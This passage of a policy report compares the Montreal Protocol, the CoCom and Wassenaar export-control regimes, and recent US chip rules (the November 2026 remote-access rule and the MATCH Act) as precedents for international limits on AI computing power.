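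### Extra time and a shared fund

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs and halons per person a year could delay the cuts by ten years, but their consumption could not exceed that level during the delay.

The 1987 text promised developing countries help but set up no fund. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense of doing without a controlled substance. Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* gives converting factories and training cooling technicians as examples. Industrialised countries contribute according to the UN scale of assessments, which mainly reflects national income. An Executive Committee with equal numbers from developing and industrialised countries approves the spending, and agencies such as the World Bank and the UN Development Programme help carry out the work. In July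 2026 the committee approved $111 million for projects in 93 countries and two wider programmes, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

A developing country that cannot meet a limit because the money or technology has not arrived may notify the secretariat. The other parties cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met and considered the case. Donors that fail to pay therefore have a weaker case for demanding that recipients comply. Voluntary aid programmes seldom include this safeguard.

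The parties decide every three years how much to put into the fund. For 2027–2029, their expert panel estimated a need of $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that in November 2026 they agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million is new money and $335 million is left over from earlier years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) gives the 2024–2026 total as a record $965 million, so the new total is about 28% lower. Donors bargain over the total, but a fixed scale sets each donor's share.

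### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

Each party reports its own production, imports and exports, and the treaty has no inspectors like those of the IAEA. This left room for cheating. From about 2012 someone was making CFC-11 again, mostly for insulating foam, even though the last deadline for ending production had passed in 2010.

Scientists outside the treaty's reporting system detected a rise in CFC-11 emissions. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and takes about half a century to break down, so they can calculate how quickly its concentration should fall if emissions stay low. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, roughly a quarter, although countries had reported almost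 no production since 2006.

These measurements pointed to eastern Asia but not to a particular country. In 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues narrowed it down with data from monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Concentrations there jumped when the wind blew from certain industrial areas. The team ran weather models backwards from the readings and traced an emissions increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year, around half of the global rise, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The source of the rest remained uncertain, partly because few stations were downwind of other industrial regions.

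Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam companies that openly admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Chinese authorities inspected factories and shut down illegal production, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The other parties did not impose trade penalties. Publicity was enough in this case, where the Chinese government had little to gain from protecting a few foam makers.

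The treaty took six or seven years to pass this test, and relied on measurements from two well-placed islands. The parties are still trying to fill the gaps in atmospheric monitoring, and in July 2026 the Fund's Executive Committee decided to pilot projects to improve it. There is now a similar mismatch for HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, between the emissions countries report and estimates from atmospheric measurements.

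### How far the precedent fits AI

Few authors have applied the Montreal Protocol to AI in any detail. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for a joint AI laboratory, cites the CFC phase-out as a precedent, and Aaron Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* mentions it briefly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to clear scientific agreement on the risk, identifiable alternatives and financial arrangements that dealt with countries' unequal burdens. It adds that AI moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate consequences for competition.

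*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) makes the most use of the ozone agreements. In 1985, governments did not know enough to set limits, so they agreed to do research first. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for this and reverses the order. States would immediately cap the computing power used in training, and a new organisation would spend up to five years working out when they could safely raise the cap. A member could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke assumes that states would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The proposal borrows the two stages of the ozone agreements but not the trade bans, which gave states a material reason to stay in.

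The comparison with AI is weakest on substitutes. People wanted cold food and cheap insulation, and would accept any chemical that provided them. Buyers of advanced AI want its abilities, which are also the source of much of the danger. CFC manufacturers could sell the replacements, whereas an AI company under a strict limit would lose its best product. *Lessons from Ozone* dates the collapse of industry resistance to within two years of the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, which is a little early. DuPont, the largest producer, did not commit to ending CFC production until March 1988, six months after governments signed the treaty. Durwood Zaelke, president of the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, told Mint that the binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes.

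A limit on AI could have a similar effect if developers could exceed it after showing that a model was safe. Companies would then need safety research to return to the market, and would pay for much of it themselves. Finke expects them to work hard to meet any such condition, whether or not the result serves its purpose. This was a smaller problem with CFCs, because chemists could test whether a replacement destroyed ozone. No comparable test exists for whether an AI system will behave safely, which is one reason a fund for AI would have to support research as well as compliance.

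AI also has far more strategic value than CFCs. A country that secretly trained a more capable AI system could gain a military or economic lead, whereas secret CFC-11 production only made foam slightly cheaper. Such a country might accept trade losses that no government would have accepted for the sake of refrigerants. Its rivals could not detect the training by sampling the atmosphere, as scientists did with CFC-11. They would also have less time to investigate, because a training run can finish in months, while the CFC-11 investigation took years.

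The adjustment rule is probably the most useful part of the treaty for AI, because any limit on computing power would need regular tightening as algorithms improved. Montreal's timetable would be too slow, since an adjustment takes a year, with six months' notice and another six months before the decision takes effect. Drafters could shorten both periods, but it would be harder to persuade the United States and China to accept limits that other countries could tighten against their wishes. Industrialised countries accepted that risk for CFCs in 1987, when substitutes were expected soon and the first cuts were small.

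## CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement: how states have coordinated export controls

When governments coordinate export controls on advanced technology, any one of them can block a change to their shared list. They have never accepted a rule like the Montreal Protocol's, which lets members outvote one another to tighten a limit. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted trade with communist states through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the members have reportedly been unable to agree on controls for advanced chips, and many have written similar rules into their own laws instead.

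### CoCom

After the Second World War, the United States wanted to help Western Europe rebuild without American technology reaching the Soviet Union. Britain and France, alarmed by Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, led negotiations on a common list of restricted goods. By January 1950 the allies had agreed on their lists and set up CoCom in Paris. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) places its secretariat in the US embassy there. CoCom eventually had 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

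CoCom had no founding treaty. Its members kept three lists, for atomic goods, munitions and industrial goods. They changed the lists only by unanimous agreement, and each enforced them through its own export law. They never published the lists, and even CoCom's existence was secret until 1953, when the US government disclosed it to answer complaints in Congress that the allies were not doing enough. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, notes that secrecy probably helped at first, because some European governments could not have defended a public agreement at home and the Soviet Union might have retaliated. The main benefit for members was knowing what the others would refuse to sell, so a government could turn down a sale with less fear that another member would take the business.

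CoCom also ruled on individual sales, which none of the later export control groups do. A member that wanted to sell certain highly restricted goods to a communist state had to request an exception, which every other member had to approve. Licensing officials, mostly from the members' Paris embassies, met once a week to consider the requests. The United States requested the most exceptions and also vetoed the most. An AI body that made chip access depend on safety would need a similar procedure for deciding which buyers qualify.

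CoCom's members argued for decades about how much to control. American officials often wanted to hold back the whole Soviet economy, and US exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million a year to less than $10 million between 1947 and 1952. European governments depended more on trade with the east and preferred to restrict only goods with a clear military use. They accepted a broad embargo during the Korean War, then secured large cuts to the lists of controlled goods in 1954 and 1958.

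### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines that could control nine axes of movement. The machines were precise enough to shape the large propellers that help submarines run quietly, and CoCom's rules barred the sale. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computerised controllers. Toshiba Machine told Japanese licensing officials that it was exporting simpler two-axis machines, and by 1983 a shipyard in Leningrad had the nine-axis machines.

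CoCom had no inspectors. It learned of Toshiba Machine's sale in late 1985, when a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom's Paris office. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial, and the case moved forward only after the United States pressed them with its own evidence. In 1987 Japanese police arrested two executives, the government barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and the chairman and president of the parent company resigned. A Tokyo court later gave the two executives suspended sentences and fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000 at the time.

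The US Congress imposed much harsher penalties. In 1988 it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years, with some exceptions, and barred both parent companies from US government contracts for the same period. CoCom could not punish anyone itself, and the Japanese fine was trivial next to the value of the sale. The penalties show that CoCom's strength lay in access to the American market, which few large manufacturers could afford to lose. Analysts have disagreed about how much the sale damaged Western security, since Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

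After the Soviet Union collapsed, many European governments saw CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy, and some were tired of American influence over their exports. The members disbanded it on 31 March 1994.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The former CoCom members still wanted to coordinate their export control lists, so they negotiated a replacement with Russia and several other states and named it after the Dutch town of Wassenaar. It now has 42 members, including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine, India and Turkey. China and Taiwan are not members, though Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has adopted similar controls.

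The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), gives the arrangement's purpose as preventing "destabilising accumulations" of conventional arms and dual-use goods, and names no target country. Decisions on individual sales are "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Members report some of their sales and refusals to each other but cannot veto one another's exports. CoCom had also forbidden members to approve a sale that another had refused. A Wassenaar member can go ahead with such a sale, and at most has to consult or inform the others.

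This freedom affected chips early on. When China launched Project 909 in the 1990s to develop its own semiconductors, Japanese, Dutch and German companies quickly sold it sensitive manufacturing equipment. US regulators were still discussing whether to approve American companies' applications, according to *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In 2001 a US Senate committee called Wassenaar the least effective of the four main export control groups. The others cover nuclear goods, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. Brockmann and Héau point out in *The multilateral export control regimes* that the decisions of all four bind their members politically but not legally.

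### From a proposal to national law

Wassenaar's members consider from 70 to more than 100 proposed changes to their lists each year, according to *Multilateral Regimes for Export Regulation*, a presentation by US Commerce Department officials (Varesi, 2022). The table follows an American proposal through the cycle, with dates from Varesi and details of the negotiations from Evans.

| When | Step | What one objecting member can do |
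|---|---|---|
| October to February | The Commerce Department collects ideas, US agencies review them, and the government submits its proposals | Nothing yet |
| March to April | The Experts Group discusses the proposals and polls every member | Signal opposition or offer different wording |
| June | Technical experts meet informally | Press for a narrower control |
| September to October | The Experts Group settles which changes go forward | Stop the proposal, which the group then drops or holds over for a year |
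| December | The plenary, the only body that can change the lists, meets for about two days | Stop one change or all of them |
| The following year | Each government amends its own rules | Delay adoption at home, but not elsewhere |

A proposal to control an item under the Wassenaar Arrangement has to show that the item is important to military capabilities, that buyers cannot easily get it outside the membership, and that governments can define it clearly and control it in practice. These criteria suit an argument about weapons better than one about AI safety. A government that wanted to restrict AI chips because their users might lose control of an AI system would have to present the danger as military, or persuade all 42 members to change the criteria.

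Most of the bargaining takes place in the Experts Group because delegations try to avoid a public political dispute at the plenary. Evans describes an unwritten rule that a sponsor must withdraw and rewrite a proposal that is still under discussion after three years. Evans also records that, well before the invasion of Ukraine, several states had vetoed every list change in a particular year to make a wider political point. The veto was therefore a known weakness, though members had mostly used it sparingly.

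Even without a veto, the process is slow. If an American company suggested a change in October 2025, the plenary could approve it in December 2026 at the earliest, and on the usual timetable the US rule would follow between April and September 2027, 18 to 23 months after the suggestion. It can take longer. The International Trade Compliance Update (2020) records a US rule of September 2020 that implemented changes agreed in December 2018. Countries whose laws refer to the Wassenaar lists can adopt a change at once.

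Slow rule-making caused problems for controls on computers. After several failed definitions in the 1980s, CoCom settled on "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. No company used this measure, so manufacturers had to run tests to find out whether they needed a licence. Wassenaar inherited the measure. During the 1990s, a computer's performance was likely to double in the roughly two years between a proposal and its adoption, so negotiators had to guess how powerful an ordinary computer would be by then. Total processing performance, the measure in today's chip rules, is easier to calculate from figures that designers already publish, but any fixed threshold will still become outdated as chips improve.

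### What Russia has blocked

Wassenaar's members negotiate in private, so most public evidence about vetoes comes from governments and lawyers who follow the talks. The law firm Akin writes in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) that Russia has consistently vetoed additions to Wassenaar's list since 2022. A January 2024 European Commission white paper referred only to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) lists quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing circuits among the affected items. In 2021, by contrast, the same members had agreed to control software for designing advanced transistors.

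Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can still agree on some changes to its control lists, although William Reinsch, a former senior export control official in the US Commerce Department, wrote in CSIS's *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* (2023) that Russia's membership had made consensus on anything virtually impossible. According to the Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the plenary of 3–4 December 2025 updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems. The statement does not mention chips. Many of the changes members still agree on loosen controls. For example, one type of industrial laser now needs a licence only above 2 kilowatts, up from 1 kilowatt. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026 with South Korea in the chair, and no results appear to have been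 published by 5 December.

The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, decides by consensus as Wassenaar does, but Russia is not a member. It recently tightened its control on machines that build DNA and RNA, lowering the threshold from continuous chains of more than 1,500 bases to chains of more than 500. This suggests that Wassenaar's problem is its membership more than the consensus rule alone. The comparison is imperfect, because most countries lose little trade to controls on chemical and biological equipment. Evans notes that Wassenaar's dual-use lists can affect a significant share of a country's exports, which gives even friendly governments more reason to object.

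### Matching national controls

In 2024 governments began to adopt export controls that Wassenaar's members had not agreed on together. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* gives a timeline that starts in February with French controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors. Britain followed in March, Canada in June, the Netherlands and Japan in September, and Norway in October. Their stated reasons were similar. Britain wanted to address weaknesses in the multilateral system, and Japan described its rules as a supplement to Wassenaar.

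The United States gave other countries a commercial reason to match its export controls. On 6 September 2024 the Commerce Department created a licence exception covering 24 technologies. If a qualifying country had an equivalent control on one of these items, American companies could export it there without applying for an individual licence, so buyers in that country did not have to wait for one. Nine European countries, Japan and Australia qualified at first for at least some of the technologies.

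This arrangement needs no treaty, secretariat or vote, and Russia cannot block it. But the United States decides whether another country's controls are equivalent, so its partners have less say than they had in CoCom, where each had a veto. The exception also coordinates only the lists of controlled items, so two governments with identical lists can still reach opposite decisions about the same buyer.

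Changes to the EU's common control list must reflect international commitments that its member states have accepted, so a Russian veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement could keep an item off the list. A member state could impose its own controls, but goods move freely inside the EU. Valdis Dombrovskis, then executive vice-president of the European Commission, warned that an exporter could send a controlled item to a member state with weaker rules and ship it abroad from there.

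The member states got around this by accepting commitments among themselves. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports that they confirmed a first set in May 2025, which let the Commission add EU-only entries later that year for quantum computers and very powerful chips. A second set took effect on 20 November 2026. The EU already controlled chips with a total processing performance score of at least 6,000. It now also controls data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density (the score divided by the area of the relevant silicon in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 therefore needs a licence if that area is 800 square millimetres, a density of 6, but not if it is 900, a density of 5.3. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system.

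EU sanctions already ban selling Russia anything on the dual-use list, so every new entry automatically extends the ban.

Other countries are adding similar controls. South Korea, the main source of high-bandwidth memory, added advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to its list on 1 September 2026. In *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), the law firm Yulchon attributes these additions to decisions of the four multilateral groups. That is hard to reconcile with the European account, since the EU needed separate commitments for similar items. South Korea may have been following the same informal understandings. Norway was also expected to copy the EU's latest list, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

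The workaround has done more to avoid the veto than to save time. The EU took almost two years to go from its January 2024 white paper to its first entries, about as long as a Wassenaar proposal takes to become law. Individual governments were faster, but companies then had to follow several sets of rules. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU pointed out that smaller companies struggled with the differences.

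### Expelling Russia, starting again or signing a treaty

In January 2024, American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", which would mean either removing Russia or carrying on without it. Keeping the organisation would preserve its secretariat, lists and its members' habit of working together. But Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member. Creating one would need the consent of all 42 states, including Russia, which has no reason to give up a seat that lets it block controls against its interests. Reinsch expects other members to oppose an expulsion too, which could turn "minus one" into "minus three or four".

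A new suppliers' group would avoid that fight. Reinsch prefers several small groups, each covering one technology and including only the countries that produce it. This fits chipmaking equipment, where the United States needed agreements with only a few allies, but it would be harder for technologies with many producers. *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* instead proposes a coalition broader than Wassenaar that includes Taiwan, Singapore and Israel. Members would share information about exports and notify each other of sales in advance. They would also coordinate enforcement, including checks on the goods' end users, which might have exposed Toshiba Machine's sale before the former employee's letter did.

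European governments worry that a new group would openly target China, which could harm their trade and invite retaliation. They also want to be sure the rules would not favour American companies. Many national laws refer to Wassenaar's lists, so abolishing Wassenaar would leave legal gaps, but a new group could work alongside it. China already argues at the UN that existing export control groups unfairly restrict developing countries' access to technology for peaceful purposes, and several developing states have supported it.

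In 2023, CSIS proposed a coalition to slow China's advanced chip industry. Such a coalition could hardly also offer China chips in return for accepting safety rules. CoCom's members had a simpler task because they wanted to restrict an adversary and did not need its cooperation.

A semiconductor treaty could make export commitments legally binding and set the conditions for access. The closest proposal is Belfield's AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would bar members from supplying AI chips to countries outside the safeguards. Governments have tried to control trade in military goods by treaty before, with poor results. In 1919 the League of Nations sponsored a convention that would have set up international licensing and disclosure for arms sales, but the United States refused to ratify it. A second convention in 1925 also failed for lack of ratifications, and a chip treaty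 would run the same risk of going unratified.

The remaining option is to keep Wassenaar for routine updates and expand the network of matching controls. CSIS reports that experts see the licence exception as the most promising route because governments can join for one technology without accepting the rest. This approach depends on officials knowing which companies make each critical product, since a missed supplier can sell what the others refuse to. It also depends on partners choosing to match the American rules. If they do not, CSIS expects Washington may go back to applying its own law to goods that foreign companies make.

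## American chip controls and the dispute with allies

Congress is close to passing the MATCH Act, which would order the Commerce Department to apply American law to chipmaking machines built by Dutch and Japanese companies. The act would first give the Netherlands and Japan a few months to adopt American limits on sales to China. In November 2026 the department also began to regulate who may rent computing power from data centres anywhere in the world. The two measures would partly substitute for a multilateral body, because companies in many countries would follow one standard. But the American government alone sets that standard, and it has changed its policy several times since January 2025.

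### The first controls and the Dutch and Japanese rules

The present system began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. The first rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data links and kept selling. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-link test and relied on processing power and density. National Law Review (2023) describes two accompanying rules. One covered manufacturing equipment, and the other added names to the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The additions were two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries,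 13 entities in all, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

American chip controls cover foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule. This rule can apply US law to a foreign-made item if its maker relied on American technology, software or equipment. TSMC uses American machines, so Washington can forbid it to make certain chips for a Chinese customer even if the chips never enter the United States. The separate de minimis rule covers foreign products in which American content exceeds a set share of the value.

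Chipmaking equipment was harder to control because some of the most important suppliers are Dutch or Japanese. During Donald Trump's first term, the Dutch company ASML was due to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and the machine had too little American content for Washington to block the sale. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by Amuse on X, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte, American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the export licence lapsed.

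In 2023 the United States reached a broader deal with Japan and the Netherlands. Japan's new licence requirements took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September. The deal covered immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water to make finer patterns. According to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, it barred exports of the most advanced models to China and required a licence for older ones. The Netherlands did not extend its rules to the older models until September 2024, and Chinese companies stockpiled them in the meantime. The companies now expose each layer several times to make more advanced chips than these machines could print in one pass.

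Just Security slightly exaggerates in describing the older machines as effectively unlicensed during the gap. ASML told shareholders in September 2024 that licensing for two of these models was moving from the American government to the Dutch one, so the United States had already claimed some control over them. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American control over foreign-made equipment, but allied suppliers kept some exemptions.

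### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H200 licences

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration's last major chip rule, sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips with few limits, China and other arms-embargoed countries remained barred, and most of the rest got quotas. The rule also controlled exports of some model weights, the numerical files that make up a trained AI model. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying buyers and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures. This resembled the bargain a multilateral AI body might offer, though the measures mostly concerned protecting chips and model files, not testing models for dangerous abilities.

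Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that officials promised a replacement, but companies remained unsure for 18 months which parts of the old guidance still applied.

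In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the licensing policy. Its conditions include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the number of the same product that the seller ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer also has to screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely. These conditions protect American supply and limit military use, but they do not require the buyer to develop AI safely.

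By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from licensing records that a House committee chairman released. If each chip was about as powerful as an H100, the approved chips would roughly equal Huawei's projected output for 2026, which Epoch AI puts at 880,000 H100 equivalents. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since said it stopped selling H200s to China. It still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland).

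### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a 132-page rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the credit to other agencies as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

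An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the site gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026) counts more than 20 such countries, including China, in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent is therefore restricted, and so is a customer that rents through an intermediary.

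The threshold of 12,000,000 is low, equal to about 760 H100 chips. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying by 8 gives a score of about 15,800 per chip. If each chip ran at 400 trillion operations per second, the rate used earlier for nuclear-style inspections, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the common threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. The rule therefore covers far more than the largest training projects. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence, as a low-volume order.

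Splitting the chips between sites does not necessarily avoid the rule, because BIS adds up access across "linked data centres", which share resources and work as one system. If a Chinese company rented 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, its total would be about 12.7 million TPP, and the operator would need a licence even though each site alone was well below the threshold.

The duty also applies after delivery if a data centre begins to serve restricted customers above the threshold. Whoever controls the chips must then get a licence, even if they had no part in importing them. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt. Sites that already provided this much access before the rule have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems,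 such as those that rank products in an online shop, but companies must report the arrangement.

Companies do most of the checking. National Law Review (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. If the operator does not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. WilmerHale adds that the operator may also need to know its customers' customers, because a tenant that appears to be permitted could be training a model for a Chinese company. A multilateral body would need much the same information, which BIS collects by making suppliers liable for what they fail to find out rather than by sending inspectors.

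A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. BIS considers these countries more likely than most to pass chips on to barred buyers. It will judge applications partly by how well each country runs its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators. Recipients with American headquarters or parent companies do not need this licence, provided the supplier sends BIS a monthly report of the parties, products and quantities. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import under the reporting requirement alone.

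The rule also makes it harder to obtain advanced chips by ordering them from a contract factory through a little-known design company. Factories must already presume that certain advanced processors are data-centre chips, and BIS has removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is from a country of concern or one of the five newly listed countries. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the tiers and the control on model weights.

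### The dispute over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate the export, re-export and transfer of goods, software and technology. A customer who rents computing power receives none of these, and BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover such services. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over cloud access. Congress has not passed that bill, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the new rule without it.

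BIS deals with the problem by regulating the hardware. When a data centre begins serving a restricted customer above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" of the chips, although nobody has moved them. This argument is probably strongest for new shipments, where the exporter knows how the buyer will use the chips. It is weaker for a foreign operator that bought its chips years ago and has only signed a new customer. Morrison Foerster also says that some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals are contestable.

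A company would find it hard to test these arguments in court, because the 2018 law exempts most export control decisions from the usual grounds for judicial review. BIS also issued the rule without consulting the public first, and will take comments until 19 January 2027 while the rule is in force. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill now before Congress, includes its own limits on remote access and might settle the question of authority.

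### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act covers the machines that make chips. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and a Senate version followed a few days later.

Under the original timetable in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), officials would list the equipment and Chinese factories to restrict within 60 days of the bill becoming law. They would immediately ask allied supplier countries to adopt equivalent limits, and brief Congress on progress by day 90. On day 150 they would either certify that every allied supplier country had done so or name those that had not. The government would then have to extend American controls to equipment from the named countries. It could lift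 those controls once an ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years.

The original bill named all immersion DUV machines, regardless of precision, and several kinds of etching and deposition tools. It also covered supplies to any factory that Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker had ever owned or controlled. It exempted existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of South Korean memory makers. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that an amendment later removed a blanket ban on one type of etching tool.

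The original bill would put almost all foreign equipment under American jurisdiction. It would cover any machine with any controlled American content, and any machine containing chips presumed to have been designed or made with American technology, which almost every modern machine contains. The government could also restrict American parts that the machines need. ASML makes light sources in San Diego for its lithography machines, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lists DUV light sources among the components that officials should consider controlling.

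Baumgartner offered that amendment, a softer version of the bill, in June for the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The table compares the amendment with the original bill and the Senate's terms, using descriptions from Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, and Amuse on X. A policy of denial means officials refuse licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant makes a strong enough case.

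| Provision | House bill, April | House amendment, June | Senate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 90 days |
| Sales to listed factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Policy of denial |
| Servicing machines there | Policy of denial | Licence required | Policy of denial |
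| Extra finding before the US acts alone | None | None | Diplomacy has failed and delay would harm national security |

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027. The Senate's full extension would move it to 28 August, when the House's 240-day deadline would also fall. Both deadlines are short compared with the time allies take to make laws. The EU, for example, took almost two years to get from a white paper to its first chip controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

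By early December 2026, the MATCH Act had cleared most of the obstacles to becoming law. Eastland reports that House and Senate leaders agreed to put it in the final defence bill, and that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December. Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act will probably pass with it. According to people familiar with the talks, the final version lets companies like ASML service restricted machines with Washington's permission, which is closer to the June text than to the original ban. They did not say which deadline it uses.

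The leaders approved two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series, one generation ahead of the H200. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues describe a draft from November that made it permanent. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require exported AI chips to be trackable. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that such tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to install software that reports their chips' location. A year earlier it had helped defeat the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips.

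### The sponsors' case

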